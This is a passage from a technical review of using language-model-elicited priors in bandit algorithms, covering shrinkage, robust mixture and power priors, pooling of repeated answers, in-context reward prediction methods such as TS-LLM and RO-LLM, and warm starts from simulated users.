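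In the worked case, the squared gap is 0.16 and noise accounts for 0.1 of that, so the estimated variance is 0.06 and the posterior mean is 0.45. The method gives the prior slightly more weight than before because the gap of 0.4 is not much larger than the standard error of 0.32. If the rewards had averaged −0.4, the estimated variance would have been 0.9 and the posterior mean −0.30.

The method works better with several coefficients, because one gives little evidence about the size of the language model's errors. Suppose there are five, with gaps of 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The estimated variance is 0.01, and the posterior moves only 9% of the way from the prior centres to the data. If the last gap were 1.5, the variance would be 0.41 and the posterior would move 80% of the way for every coefficient, including the four whose centres were fine. Giving each coefficient its own variance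 avoids this, but each variance is then estimated from a single gap.

Zou and Liu take a guarantee from classical results on shrinkage. In the orthogonal case with five or more coefficients, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than using no prior, whatever the true coefficients are. Estimates of individual coefficients can still get worse, and the guarantee does not cover comparisons with priors centred at zero.

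The main danger for a bandit is a variance estimate that is too low. If the ten rewards had averaged 0.5, the formula would have returned a variance of zero. The posterior would then be fixed at 0.6 with no uncertainty, and Thompson sampling would stop exploring after only ten observations. A lower limit on the variance prevents this.

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, set the scale by cross-validation instead. They fit the regression on four fifths of the data with many prior strengths, score each strength on the remaining fifth, repeat this for each fifth, and keep the strength that predicts best. They take only the centres and relative widths of the priors from language models, because elicited judgements are more reliable about which effects are larger or less certain than about absolute sizes. The procedure needs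 enough data for the scores to differ. In an animal-feed experiment with 124 training rows, the scores were almost the same at every strength, and the procedure ended with practically no prior. A programme with 29 recipients might well have the same problem.

### Mixing the elicited prior with a vague one

Another option is to allow explicitly for the possibility that the language model's answer is worthless. The prior becomes a mixture: with probability $w$ the elicited distribution applies, and with probability $1-w$ a much wider one does. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, study this design for trials that borrow data from earlier ones, where statisticians call it a robust mixture prior. The rewards update both components in the usual way and also change the weight between them:

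$$\tilde w = \frac{w\, m_{\text{elicited}}(y)}{w\, m_{\text{elicited}}(y) + (1-w)\, m_{\text{vague}}(y)}$$

Each $m(y)$ is the marginal likelihood of the observed rewards under its component. The elicited prior gains weight if it made those rewards more probable than the vague prior did.

For example, suppose the elicited prior and a vague component with centre 0 and variance 1 each start with a weight of 0.50. An average reward of 0.2 raises the elicited prior's weight to 0.62 and gives a posterior mean of 0.32. An average reward of −0.4 lowers the weight to 0.17 and gives a posterior mean of −0.28, whereas the fixed prior would have given 0.10.

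Making the vague component too wide keeps the mixture from discounting an elicited prior that the data contradict. With a variance of 100, the vague component spreads its probability over so many values that it makes any particular average very improbable. After the same contradictory average of −0.4, the elicited prior would have a weight of 0.65, more than it started with. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. The usual recommendation is a variance equal to that of a single observation, which here is 1.

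Where the vague component is centred also matters. Weru and colleagues simulated a trial with 20 patients that borrowed from an earlier one with 15. When they centred a normal vague component on the earlier result, the false positive rate rose towards 100% as the two trials diverged. Even after the informative component had lost all its weight, the vague one still pulled the estimate towards the earlier result by a fixed fraction of the gap between the trials. They found they could limit the problem by giving the vague component heavier tails than a normal distribution has, or by centring it on the new data. The second option uses the data twice, but this caused no trouble in their simulations.

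Mixtures can also produce a posterior with two peaks, one near the elicited centre and one near the data. The posterior mean may then fall between them, at a value that neither component supports. Weru and colleagues interpret widely separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict, so a programme should look at the whole distribution before relying on its mean. They advise choosing the starting weight according to how plausible it is that the borrowed information applies. Using a distribution for the weight instead of a fixed value does not change the estimates, as long as the distribution's mean equals that value.

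### Accepting or rejecting the prior

A gate is cruder. It compares the elicited centre with a first estimate from the data and either uses the whole prior or discards it. Zou and Liu tested this rule:

$$\text{accept if}\quad \lVert m_0 - \hat\beta\rVert \le \lVert\hat\beta\rVert$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimate under a weak prior centred at zero with variance 1. In the earlier comparison, the elicited centre does better than zero if it is closer to the true coefficients. The gate applies the same rule with $\hat\beta$ in place of the true coefficients.

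With ten observations, that is a rough substitute. In the worked case, the gate accepts the centre of 0.6 whenever the average reward is at least 0.33. If the true effect is exactly 0.6, as the language model predicted, the gate still rejects the model's answer about 20% of the time. If the true effect is zero, the gate accepts the answer about 15% of the time. When the average reward is near the threshold, one more prompt patient can determine whether the prior is used at all.

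The gate has another weakness when there are several coefficients, because its threshold grows with their overall estimated size. When one or two are very large, the threshold becomes too loose, and a prior that gets the dominant effect half right will pass even if everything else in it is wrong. This happened on an air-quality dataset in which two features almost determined the outcome, and the gate accepted a harmful prior every time.

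### Discounting, as in clinical trials

Trial statisticians have long faced a similar problem with data from earlier studies, which are relevant but not quite about the same patients. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, gives such data a reduced weight. It raises the likelihood $L$ of the old data $D_0$ to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

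The parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the prior the analyst would have used without the old data. At $a_0 = 0$, the old data have no effect. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) explains that $a_0 = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior from the old study. For reply counts, $a_0$ multiplies the counts. The programme used a power prior with $a_0 = 0.05$ when it counted each of its 200 simulated sends as a twentieth of a real one and got Beta(7,5). For a normal prior, $a_0$ divides the variance, so $a_0 = 0.5$ turns a variance of 0.1 into 0.2. Some bandit methods also lower the weight of predicted rewards as real ones come in.

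The value of $a_0$ can also be learned from how well the old and new data agree, but this requires care with the constant factors that likelihoods usually omit. These cancel when $a_0$ is fixed but not when it is unknown. For example, recording 120 replies as a total instead of as a sequence multiplies the likelihood by the number of possible orderings. Raising that enormous number to the power $a_0$ would favour large values of $a_0$ without any evidence for them. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) sets out the standard fix, which rescales the prior for each value of $a_0$ so that the constants cancel again.

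Even then, the data provide little information about $a_0$. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example in which an old trial estimated an effect of 0.16 and a new one 0.15, both with a standard error of 0.06. Despite this close agreement, the average value of $a_0$ rises only from 0.50, under a uniform starting distribution, to about 0.58. Close results are also fairly common when the old data deserve only half weight, so one comparison cannot establish that they deserve full weight. With a language model's prior, the programme has only one such comparison for each coefficient. It is probably more honest to fix $a_0$ in advance and report how the conclusions change at other values.

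The next table shows each method's posterior mean for the tally message at three possible average rewards. The elicited centre is 0.6, the variance is 0.1, and the message has been sent ten times.

| Method | Average 0.5 | Average 0.2 | Average −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Fixed prior | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Power prior, $a_0 = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Scale from marginal likelihood | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
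| Mixture, equal starting weights | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| Gate | 0.55 | 0.18 | −0.36 |

When the average is −0.4, the methods that react to conflict all give estimates close to the data. They disagree most at 0.2, where the gap is large enough to matter but small enough that it could be noise. Weru and colleagues found the same pattern in their trials. Moderate conflict did more damage than somewhat larger conflict because the borrowed information was wrong but still had weight. No method avoids this problem entirely, since any method that benefits from a good prior must give some weight to a moderately bad one. Zou and Liu recommend the mixture or the data-chosen scale unless there is an independent check on the centre, and in their tests the mixture did less harm than the gate.

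### Pooling repeated answers

All of this assumes a single elicited prior, but a programme will often have asked the same question several times. Take the three answers from the earlier example, with centres of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 each. Moment matching replaces their mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

$$m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} m_k, \qquad S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} S_k + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, \ldots, m_K)$$

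The prior's variance is the average stated variance, 0.04, plus 0.027 for the disagreement between the answers. If the noise variance is 1, the prior has the same weight as 15 observations. Asking the question more often does not increase that weight.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions together instead, which means adding their precisions:

$$S^{-1} = \sum_k S_k^{-1}, \qquad m = S \sum_k S_k^{-1} m_k$$

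The centre is still 0.5, but the pooled prior now weighs as much as 75 observations, and with twenty such answers it would weigh as much as 500. Three scattered answers give the same variance as three identical ones because the calculation does not account for disagreement.

Adding precisions is correct if each answer is an independent measurement of the true coefficient. Zou and Liu prove that, with no other prior information, the logarithmic pool is then the exact posterior. In their test with paraphrases, however, the answers had nearly the same errors. Averaging does not remove a shared error from the pool's centre, but the pooled variance still shrinks towards zero as answers are added, so the probability that the pool's interval contains the true value falls to zero.

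Suppose the true coefficient is 0.2 and the shared error is 0.3. Twenty answers centred near 0.5 would give a pooled 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.59. By the crossover formula, the pooled prior helps only up to 11 observations, and at around 500 observations its squared error is more than eleven times that of using no prior. The moment-matched prior has the same centre but a variance of 0.067, so it helps at every sample size. Zou and Liu also found shared errors across repeated draws and between models from two companies, so the problem is not limited to paraphrases.

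Huang also recommends logarithmic pooling, but with weights that add up to one, which avoids the worst of this. For Beta priors, this means averaging the counts instead of adding them. Gemini 2.5 turned a weak suspicion that a coin favours heads into Beta(1.6,1.4) and a weak suspicion of tails into Beta(1.5,2.0), and the equal-weight pool was Beta(1.55,1.70). Huang describes the pooled prior as slightly broader than both inputs, but its variance lies between theirs, so the disagreement has not added any uncertainty. One advantage of the method is that pooling the priors and then updating gives the same result as updating each prior and then pooling. With a mixture, the order can matter, because new data change the weight each component should get.

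Langseth and colleagues instead measure uncertainty only by the spread of the answers, ignoring any stated standard deviation. They drew 50 sets of coefficients from each model version. On a dataset of Boston house prices, Claude Opus 4.5 returned the same number all 50 times for four of the eleven coefficients. The estimated variance for those four was zero, so the strength of the prior was determined by a tiny constant they had added to avoid dividing by zero. In effect, this fixed the coefficients at the language model's values. Moment matching avoids this problem because the stated variances keep the total variance above zero.

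A more careful pooling method can include a separate bias for each model and keep the variance from shrinking below the differences between models, so that twenty answers from one model don't count as twenty independent estimates. But only observed rewards can reveal an error that all the models share, because the models would give the same answers whether the truth were 0.2 and the error 0.3 or the truth were 0.5 and the error zero.

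### Where there are no observations

If the programme never sends the tally message, that message's column in $X$ contains only zeros and adds nothing to the precision. If the prior also treats the coefficients as independent, the posterior for the tally message is the same as its prior. Even after ten thousand sends of the other two messages, its centre is still 0.6 and its variance is still 0.1.

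The adaptive methods do not remove this problem, because they adjust the prior for the tally message by extrapolating from the other messages. If the language model's centres for the plain and family messages turn out badly wrong, a shared scale will also widen the prior for the tally message, which is reasonable if the model's errors are of similar size everywhere. The centre, however, stays at 0.6. A mixture over all the coefficients would shift the estimate for the tally message towards the vague component's default centre of zero, without correcting it.

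Gaps in the data can be less obvious than a message that nobody has sent. If older patients always had better records, in exact proportion to their age, the rewards would show only the combined effect of age and record. The prior alone would determine how to divide that effect between the two coefficients, and the division would matter for any older patient with a poor record.

The same limit applies when the data come from one population and the decisions concern another. Langseth and colleagues point out that no procedure can determine from the first population alone which of its relationships will hold in the second. More data from the first population only make the estimate more precise, and it may be an estimate of the wrong quantity. Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because its test data also come from the first population. Langseth and colleagues trained one model on about 27,000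 private-sector workers to predict the incomes of people in other sectors, and cross-validation reduced the weight of the elicited prior almost to nothing. The results could not show whether the prior contained nothing useful about the other sectors or contained useful information that the procedure could not detect.

A bandit can fill some of these gaps by exploring, unless its prior is so pessimistic that it avoids the arms in question. If nobody is allowed to try an action, no observed reward can correct the centre of its elicited prior, so the programme has to judge that number on other grounds.

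## Can a language model predict the rewards itself?

Eliciting a prior requires the language model only once, before the first message goes out. When the language model does the regression itself, the programme queries it every day, with the record so far in the prompt. This is called in-context learning because the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Nobody has to choose the form of the reward function, and the prior is whatever the model would predict with an empty history.

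*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents three algorithms in which a language model predicts rewards and a classical bandit algorithm uses the predictions to choose an arm. The bandit algorithm makes the choice because earlier studies had found that language models often explore poorly when they choose the arms themselves.

The prompt for numerical problems is very short. It contains a request for the function value at the last input, a note that each value comes from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and a list of past inputs and outputs. Each input is a list of an arm's features. The algorithm sends the prompt once for each arm, with that arm's features at the end. Because the prompt includes no description of what the features or rewards are, the model can use only general expectations about functions, such as that similar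 inputs tend to give similar outputs. Its knowledge of patients or reminders would matter only if the prompt described them.

### TS-LLM: exploring by temperature

Thompson sampling needs a random draw for each arm. TS-LLM gets it from the randomness in the language model's output, which the temperature setting controls. The model divides its log-probabilities by the temperature before it samples. Suppose the model is asked for the reply rate of the tally message and would answer 0.5 with probability 0.6, 0.6 with probability 0.3 and 0.7 with probability 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 1.5 they become about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16. At a temperature of 0 the model always answers 0.5.

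In each round, TS-LLM prompts the language model for one reward prediction per arm, picks the arm with the highest prediction, and adds the observed reward to the history. The temperature starts high, so that the predictions vary and many arms are tried, and falls over later rounds. On a problem with linear rewards, Sun and colleagues found that a falling temperature gave lower regret than any of the fixed temperatures they tried.

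The temperature schedule depends only on the round number. Suppose the programme has sent the family message 90 times and the tally message twice. Ordinary Thompson sampling would draw from a narrow distribution for the family message and a wide one for the tally message. TS-LLM uses the same low temperature for both. The model's answers about the tally message may vary more, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this.

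### RO-LLM: a separate rule for exploring

The "RO" in RO-LLM stands for regression oracle, a predictor of rewards that a bandit algorithm calls before adding its own exploration. Chen and colleagues' survey wrongly expands it as "robust optimization." RO-LLM sets the temperature to 0 and uses SquareCB for exploration, an algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin designed in *Beyond UCB* (2020) to work with any regression oracle.

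SquareCB works with losses, where lower is better. Let $b$ be the arm with the lowest predicted loss. The algorithm gives every other arm a probability that shrinks as its predicted loss rises above that of $b$, and gives $b$ the rest:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma\,(\hat\ell_a - \hat\ell_b)} \quad (a \neq b), \qquad p_b = 1 - \sum_{a \neq b} p_a$$

Here $\hat\ell_a$ is the predicted loss of arm $a$. Foster and Rakhlin set $\mu$ to the number of arms, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the arm with the lowest predicted loss.

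For the three reminders, with a silence counted as a loss of 1, the language model might predict losses of 0.2 for the tally, 0.3 for the family message and 0.6 for the plain one. With $\mu = 3$ and $\gamma = 10$, the family message gets a probability of 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, the plain one gets 1/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.14, and the tally gets the remaining 0.61. With $\gamma = 1$, the probabilities for the tally, family message and plain message would be 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, which is close to choosing at random. With $\gamma = 100$, they would be 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

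This rule offers some protection against a bad prior. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 10$ no message can have a probability below 1/13, however high a loss the language model predicts for it. In the earlier example, Bayes-UCB took nearly ninety sends to try a message whose prior was too pessimistic. However, SquareCB also keeps trying messages that really are bad, and the protection works only if the language model revises its prediction once the new replies are in the prompt.

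Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret bound for SquareCB. With $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T) \le 4\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{K\,T\log(2/\delta)}$$

$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is an upper bound on how much the oracle's total squared error can exceed that of the best function in some fixed class, which must contain the true reward function. The bound must hold for every possible sequence of situations and choices. Standard algorithms for linear regression have such a bound, and it grows only as the logarithm of $T$. Sun and colleagues do not prove one for a prompted language model, so RO-LLM uses SquareCB's rule without its guarantee.

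The guarantee is also informative only over long runs. For a linear model with twelve coefficients, four for each message, the first term of the bound is already about 750 after 300 rounds, although a programme can lose at most 300 replies in that time. The theorem is useful for the rate at which the bound grows, and a lasting error in the oracle removes that benefit. Such an error could come from a wrong assumption about patients built into a language model's predictions. If the predictions stay wrong by 0.1, their total squared error grows as $0.01\,T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a similar bound for reward models that cannot fit the true rewards, with an extra term proportional to the error times $\sqrt{K}\,T$.

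### Learning from comparisons

Some feedback comes as a preference between two options. A programme might show a recipient two reminders and ask which one is more helpful. This is a dueling bandit problem, in which the algorithm picks two arms per round and the only feedback is which one wins. The usual assumption is that each arm $i$ has a hidden reward $f_i$ and that arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(f_1 - f_2)})$.

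The third algorithm, TS-LLM-DB, has the language model predict these probabilities from earlier comparisons. For each arm, the model estimates the probability of beating each of several randomly drawn opponents, and the algorithm averages the estimates. The arm with the highest average becomes the first of the pair, and the arm with the highest predicted probability of beating it becomes the second. Both steps use a falling temperature, which is lower for the first arm because the algorithm recommends that arm as best.

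With 16 arms and 15 opponents each, this takes 256 queries per round, or 38,400 in a run of 150 rounds. In simulations with linear and squared rewards, TS-LLM-DB had much lower regret than choosing at random, the only alternative Sun and colleagues tried. They also made the comparisons more reliable by multiplying reward differences by ten, so an arm better by 0.3 won 95% of the time instead of 57%.

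Sun and colleagues gave the language model the difference between the two arms' features when rewards were linear, and both lists of features when rewards were squared. A programme would therefore have to know which case it was in before it could write the prompt. This undercuts their claim that none of the three methods requires anyone to specify the form of the reward function.

### What the experiments found

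The main simulations had 16 arms with four numerical features each and ran for 100 rounds, repeated ten times. The reward was a linear, squared or sine function of the features, or a random smooth function drawn from a Gaussian process. Both TS-LLM and RO-LLM, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, had lower regret than the same model choosing the arms itself, even with the best of 32 prompts from an earlier study and with the arms' features added in different places.

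The more demanding comparison is with Linear UCB, an upper confidence bound algorithm that fits a linear regression and uses no language model. On linear rewards, TS-LLM did about as well as Linear UCB, and RO-LLM did worse. Both TS-LLM and Linear UCB had advantages that a real programme would lack. Sun and colleagues picked TS-LLM's temperature schedule on the same linear problem, and they tried a hundred exploration settings for Linear UCB and gave it the true noise variance. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, did not report this comparison. For the other three reward functions, the paper still reports no comparison with a classical algorithm, although algorithms based on Gaussian processes exist for such cases. Those results show only that GPT-3.5-Turbo works better for predicting rewards than for choosing arms.

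RO-LLM may have lost to TS-LLM because it explored too much, though Sun and colleagues think TS-LLM won because random output explores well. If they set $\mu$ to 16, as the theorem does, even an arm whose predicted loss is one unit below all the others gets a probability of only 0.42 at $\gamma = 10$, the largest value they tried, and 0.12 at $\gamma = 1$. Their own test is consistent with too much exploration, since regret was much worse at $\gamma = 1$ than at 5 or 10, and $\gamma = 10$ was best on linear rewards. However, RO-LLM's results varied less from run to run, which could matter to a programme that gets only one run.

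Sun and colleagues also tested TS-LLM on two sets of labelled text, where the reward depends on whether the algorithm chooses the right label. In the first, it fills a blank in a passage with one of ten names, such as "Halloween" and "Ottoman Empire". In the second, it matches a product description to one of ten category codes, such as 2571 and 1471. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, TS-LLM did about as well as direct choice on the names and far better on the codes. Its advantage on the codes grew with 30 arms, and in the 2026 version it had the same advantage with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in three repetitions each.

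So the method gained most where the language model had no prior information about the arms. A code like 2571 has no meaning, so any algorithm has to learn from rewards what it stands for. When the names were meaningful, the model's prior information was enough, and the bandit algorithm around it added little. This is good evidence for leaving exploration to a classical algorithm, but it has little bearing on whether language models make good reward priors. Sun and colleagues did not test misleading names, where a prior does the most damage and where Austin and colleagues saw direct choice fail badly.

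None of these rewards were sparse either, despite the heading under which Chen and colleagues list the paper. Every choice brought immediate feedback from a formula or a stored label, and no patients or users took part. Most of the results come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations behind current models. Newer models may well predict rewards much better from the same examples.

### Is randomness from temperature a posterior?

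Even if TS-LLM's predictions improved, it would still be unclear whether its exploration reflects posterior uncertainty. Chen and colleagues describe its temperature as a proxy for that uncertainty. Sun and colleagues compare it to ensembles, in which an algorithm trains several neural networks and picks one at random to make each decision. But each ensemble member, like a draw of regression coefficients, is a complete reward function that scores every arm. TS-LLM draws a separate answer for each arm, so its predictions in a given round need not fit any single reward function.

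A deeper difficulty is that a prediction of the next outcome mixes uncertainty that more data would remove with noise that will always be there, and Thompson sampling should respond only to the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, but a single toss of the second coin reveals how it will land every time, while tossing the fair coin reveals nothing about its later tosses.

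The mistake is serious when rewards are noisy. Suppose the programme has sent two messages thousands of times, enough to establish that their reply rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Thompson sampling would almost always send the first. Suppose another algorithm instead simulates one outcome for each message, either a reply or silence, and sends the message with the better result, breaking ties at random. It will send the worse message 40% of the time, losing an average of 24 replies every 300 rounds, and will never improve. Averaging many simulated outcomes doesn't help, because the averages settle at 0.6 and 0.4 and the algorithm stops exploring, even when there is little evidence about a message.

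Lowering the temperature over time limits the loss by reducing the noise, but it also reduces useful uncertainty. The simulations by Sun and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this problem because their rewards had a noise variance of only 0.02. A yes-or-no reply that is yes about half the time has a variance of about 0.25, more than twelve times as much.

It is also unclear what the spread of a language model's answers represents when the prompt asks for a number. The model may give an estimate of the average reward, and the spread of repeated estimates need not reflect how much evidence there is. For example, the identical coefficients that Langseth and colleagues got from Claude Opus 4.5 are hardly evidence of certainty. A programme can check this by comparing the spread of answers after 6 replies in 10 sends with the spread after 60 in 100. A posterior that started flat has a standard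 deviation of 0.14 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. If the spread of the model's answers does not shrink by a similar factor, it is not behaving like a posterior.

Cai and colleagues propose a way to get a real posterior draw from a model that predicts outcomes. The algorithm samples the next outcome, adds it to the history, and repeats until no outcomes are missing. The average over the completed history is one draw. For example, with a Beta(6,4) prior on the reply rate, the first imagined send has a 6/10 chance of a reply. The chance for the next is 7/11 if the first gets a reply and 6/11 if it doesn't. Early imagined replies make later ones more likely, so each completed history settles near its own reply rate, and over many histories those rates follow the Beta(6,4) distribution. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to contextual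 bandits by also generating the contexts of future rounds.

The procedure gives a correct draw only if the model's predictions are consistent with one another. In particular, imagined data should not change the prediction on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. The Beta example has this property, since 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 is again 0.6. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested for it on simple synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found violations in some settings, including predictions that drifted as the imagined sequences grew longer. A programme that filled in missing patients this way could therefore change its estimate of the reply rate without sending any messages.

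Later work is more favourable, though it does not test rewards. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. The probabilities shifted over the first five or so answers and then settled, and starting the list with a few independently sampled answers removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues caution that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

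*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) argues that such violations should be judged by how much they worsen predictions. With 256 examples of a yes-or-no outcome, Qwen2.5 7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per outcome higher than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. Near a reply rate of one half, this corresponds to an error of roughly eight percentage points, while the statistical uncertainty after 256 outcomes is about three. The 14B model came closer, at 0.011 bits, or about six points. If a programme has only yes-or-no counts, the Beta formula is exact and free.

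### Repeated queries against cheap bandits

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero et al., 2026) estimates uncertainty from repeated answers. Its algorithm, LLMP-UCB, prompts the model for each arm's reward several times at a temperature of 0.6, then scores the arm by the mean of the answers plus their standard deviation. A variant covers all the arms in one prompt. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that the standard deviation mixes real uncertainty with sampling noise, so the two-coin objection applies here too.

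They tested it on simulated film recommendations with six reward functions, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two rewards depended on text, one based on standard text-processing scores and the other on a language model acting as judge. The other four were numerical: a linear rule, a polynomial, a rule about odd and even numbers, and a mixture of sines, exponentials and similar functions. The table gives total regret, averaged over five runs. The rewards have different scales, so the columns can't be compared.

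| Method | Text scores | Model as judge | Linear | Polynomial | Odd–even | Sines etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB (no language model) | 10.2 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 351.9 | 181.6 | 23.0 |
| LLMP-UCB, one prompt per arm | 17.2 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 378.6 | 150.0 | 23.2 |
| LLMP-UCB, all arms in one prompt | 2.6 | 35.6 | 65.7 | 374.2 | 150.0 | 103.7 |
| Language model picks the arm | 11.5 | 36.0 | 190.0 | 302.7 | 346.6 | 43.7 |
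| The same, without past rewards | 12.7 | 180.6 | 220.0 | 885.2 | 265.2 | 258.6 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 130.4 | 256.2 | 568.2 | 297.2 | 297.5 |

The language model helped most clearly on the text scores, where asking about all arms in one joint prompt gave three quarters less regret than LinUCB. Asking about each arm separately did worse than LinUCB, so the gain came from letting the model compare the arms. On the judged rewards, the differences between LinUCB and the three methods that combine a language model with past rewards are about as large as the variation between runs. These rewards also favour language models, because the task is to predict another language model's scores. On numerical rewards, LinUCB was best or nearly tied for best in two of the four cases, and in the last case the joint prompt had more than four times LinUCB's regret.

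In the row without past rewards, the language model relies on its prior alone. It beat random choice in four columns, though clearly only on the text scores, and did worse in the other two. On the judged rewards, it had 39% more regret than random choice, but the same approach came close to the best result when the prompt included past rewards. Feedback corrected a poor prior in that case, so the same correction would not be possible where feedback is missing.

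Berdica and colleagues then tested the methods on sorting bank customers' complaints into 77 categories and questions into 6 or 50, with a reward for each correct label. They gave the numerical bandits text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LinUCB on embeddings often matched or beat the methods that query a language model at every step, and they reported that it cost orders of magnitude less. The joint prompt did badly with the 77 similar categories and was the slowest method.

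With embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers per text, LinUCB learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With up to 768 numbers, it reached a higher accuracy but needed more rounds. A programme with few replies would have to use short embeddings. An embedding also does not itself predict rewards. Two reminders can have similar embeddings because both mention family, but only replies can show whether such reminders work. The comparison favours embeddings where feedback is plentiful, as it was in these tests, but does not show how well they would work with 29 recipients and a delayed reward.

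### When is a language model worth the cost?

Berdica and colleagues propose a two-step diagnostic based on their results. The first step requires only judgement. If the reward depends on understanding a text in a way that similarity between texts cannot capture, they recommend a language model. If it depends on numbers or other structured data, even non-linearly, a numerical bandit should be enough. They describe this as a heuristic, and the polynomial reward in their table may be an exception. There, letting the language model choose directly gave the lowest average regret, though the margin was not wide given the variation between runs.

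In doubtful cases, the second step is to run LinUCB on embeddings of increasing length and compare its accuracy with that of a language model. If LinUCB gets close with short or medium embeddings, the language model is not worth its cost. This comparison requires plenty of recorded rewards, or a simulator, and at least one trial of the language model. A new programme with sparse rewards has none of these, so it has to rely on the first step.

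For the reminder programme, the first step suggests that daily queries are unnecessary. The programme has three fixed messages and three numerical features, which a logistic regression handles easily. It lacks information about how patients respond, but a language model can supply that once, as a prior whose weight the programme controls. Daily prediction would make more sense if the programme wrote a new message for each recipient from clinic notes, because every arm would then be new and its wording would matter. Even then, SquareCB's explicit rule has a practical advantage over temperature because it gives the probability of each message before the programme sends it. Anyone who later wants to estimate from the records how a different policy would have done needs those probabilities.

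## Does a language model prior save real trials?

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, used a language model to simulate users. This gives online learning a warm start, meaning that it begins with simulated data rather than with no data. A program generates a fictional user, turns the user's features into a short description and prompts the language model to answer as that person. The model then chooses between two arms at a time. In the full version it sees every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an option for its position, and each arm's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. LinUCB, the linear upper confidence bound algorithm from the last section, trains on these answers and then continues learning from real users, giving each simulated choice the same weight as a real one.

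The first test was to choose among four styles of fundraising email for a charity. No real donors took part; GPT-4o generated 1,000 fictional donors and the style each preferred. Bandits pretrained on answers from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Small had 14% to 17% less regret over 1,000 steps than a bandit without pretraining. This mostly shows that different language models give similar answers about donors' preferences.

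The second test used real choices from a 2020 survey, in which 1,970 Americans each chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects and other attributes. Because the survey recorded which vaccine each person preferred, Alamdari and colleagues could replay the choices to a bandit and score any recommendation it made, although no respondent received one. Pretraining the bandit on 10,000 simulated users cut regret over the first 1,000 choices by 19% to 20%, depending on the language model. When they left personal details out of the user descriptions, regret still fell by 15% with GPT-3.5.

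With GPT-3.5 and full descriptions, the reduction in regret fell from 19% after 1,000 choices to 8% after all 9,855. The number of wrong recommendations avoided almost certainly kept growing, however. It could have shrunk only if total regret grew less than 2.4-fold while the number of choices grew nearly tenfold, which is unlikely because some choices are unpredictable for any algorithm. The feedback was also far from sparse, because every choice was answered immediately and the answer revealed the reward of both arms.

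### How wrong can the simulated answers be?

In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) returned to the vaccine survey, had GPT-4o simulate the choices, and flipped a random share of them before pretraining. The table gives the reduction in regret compared with no pretraining, averaged over ten runs. A negative number means pretraining increased regret.

| Choices flipped | 1,000 simulated choices | 10,000 simulated choices |
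|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

The advantage is nearly gone when 40% of the answers are flipped at random, and it has reversed at 50%, where the answers carry no information. The bandit did worse at 50% than one that started with no prior, because it counted 10,000 random answers as 10,000 observations and was slow to learn from real ones. This harm comes from the prior's scale, and a discount like the power prior's would reduce it.

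The 40% comes on top of the errors GPT-4o had already made, so a programme cannot compare it with its own model's error rate. If GPT-4o's choices matched those of real respondents 70% of the time, flipping 40% of them would lower the match to 54%. In that case, the warm start still helped a little when the answers were barely better than chance.

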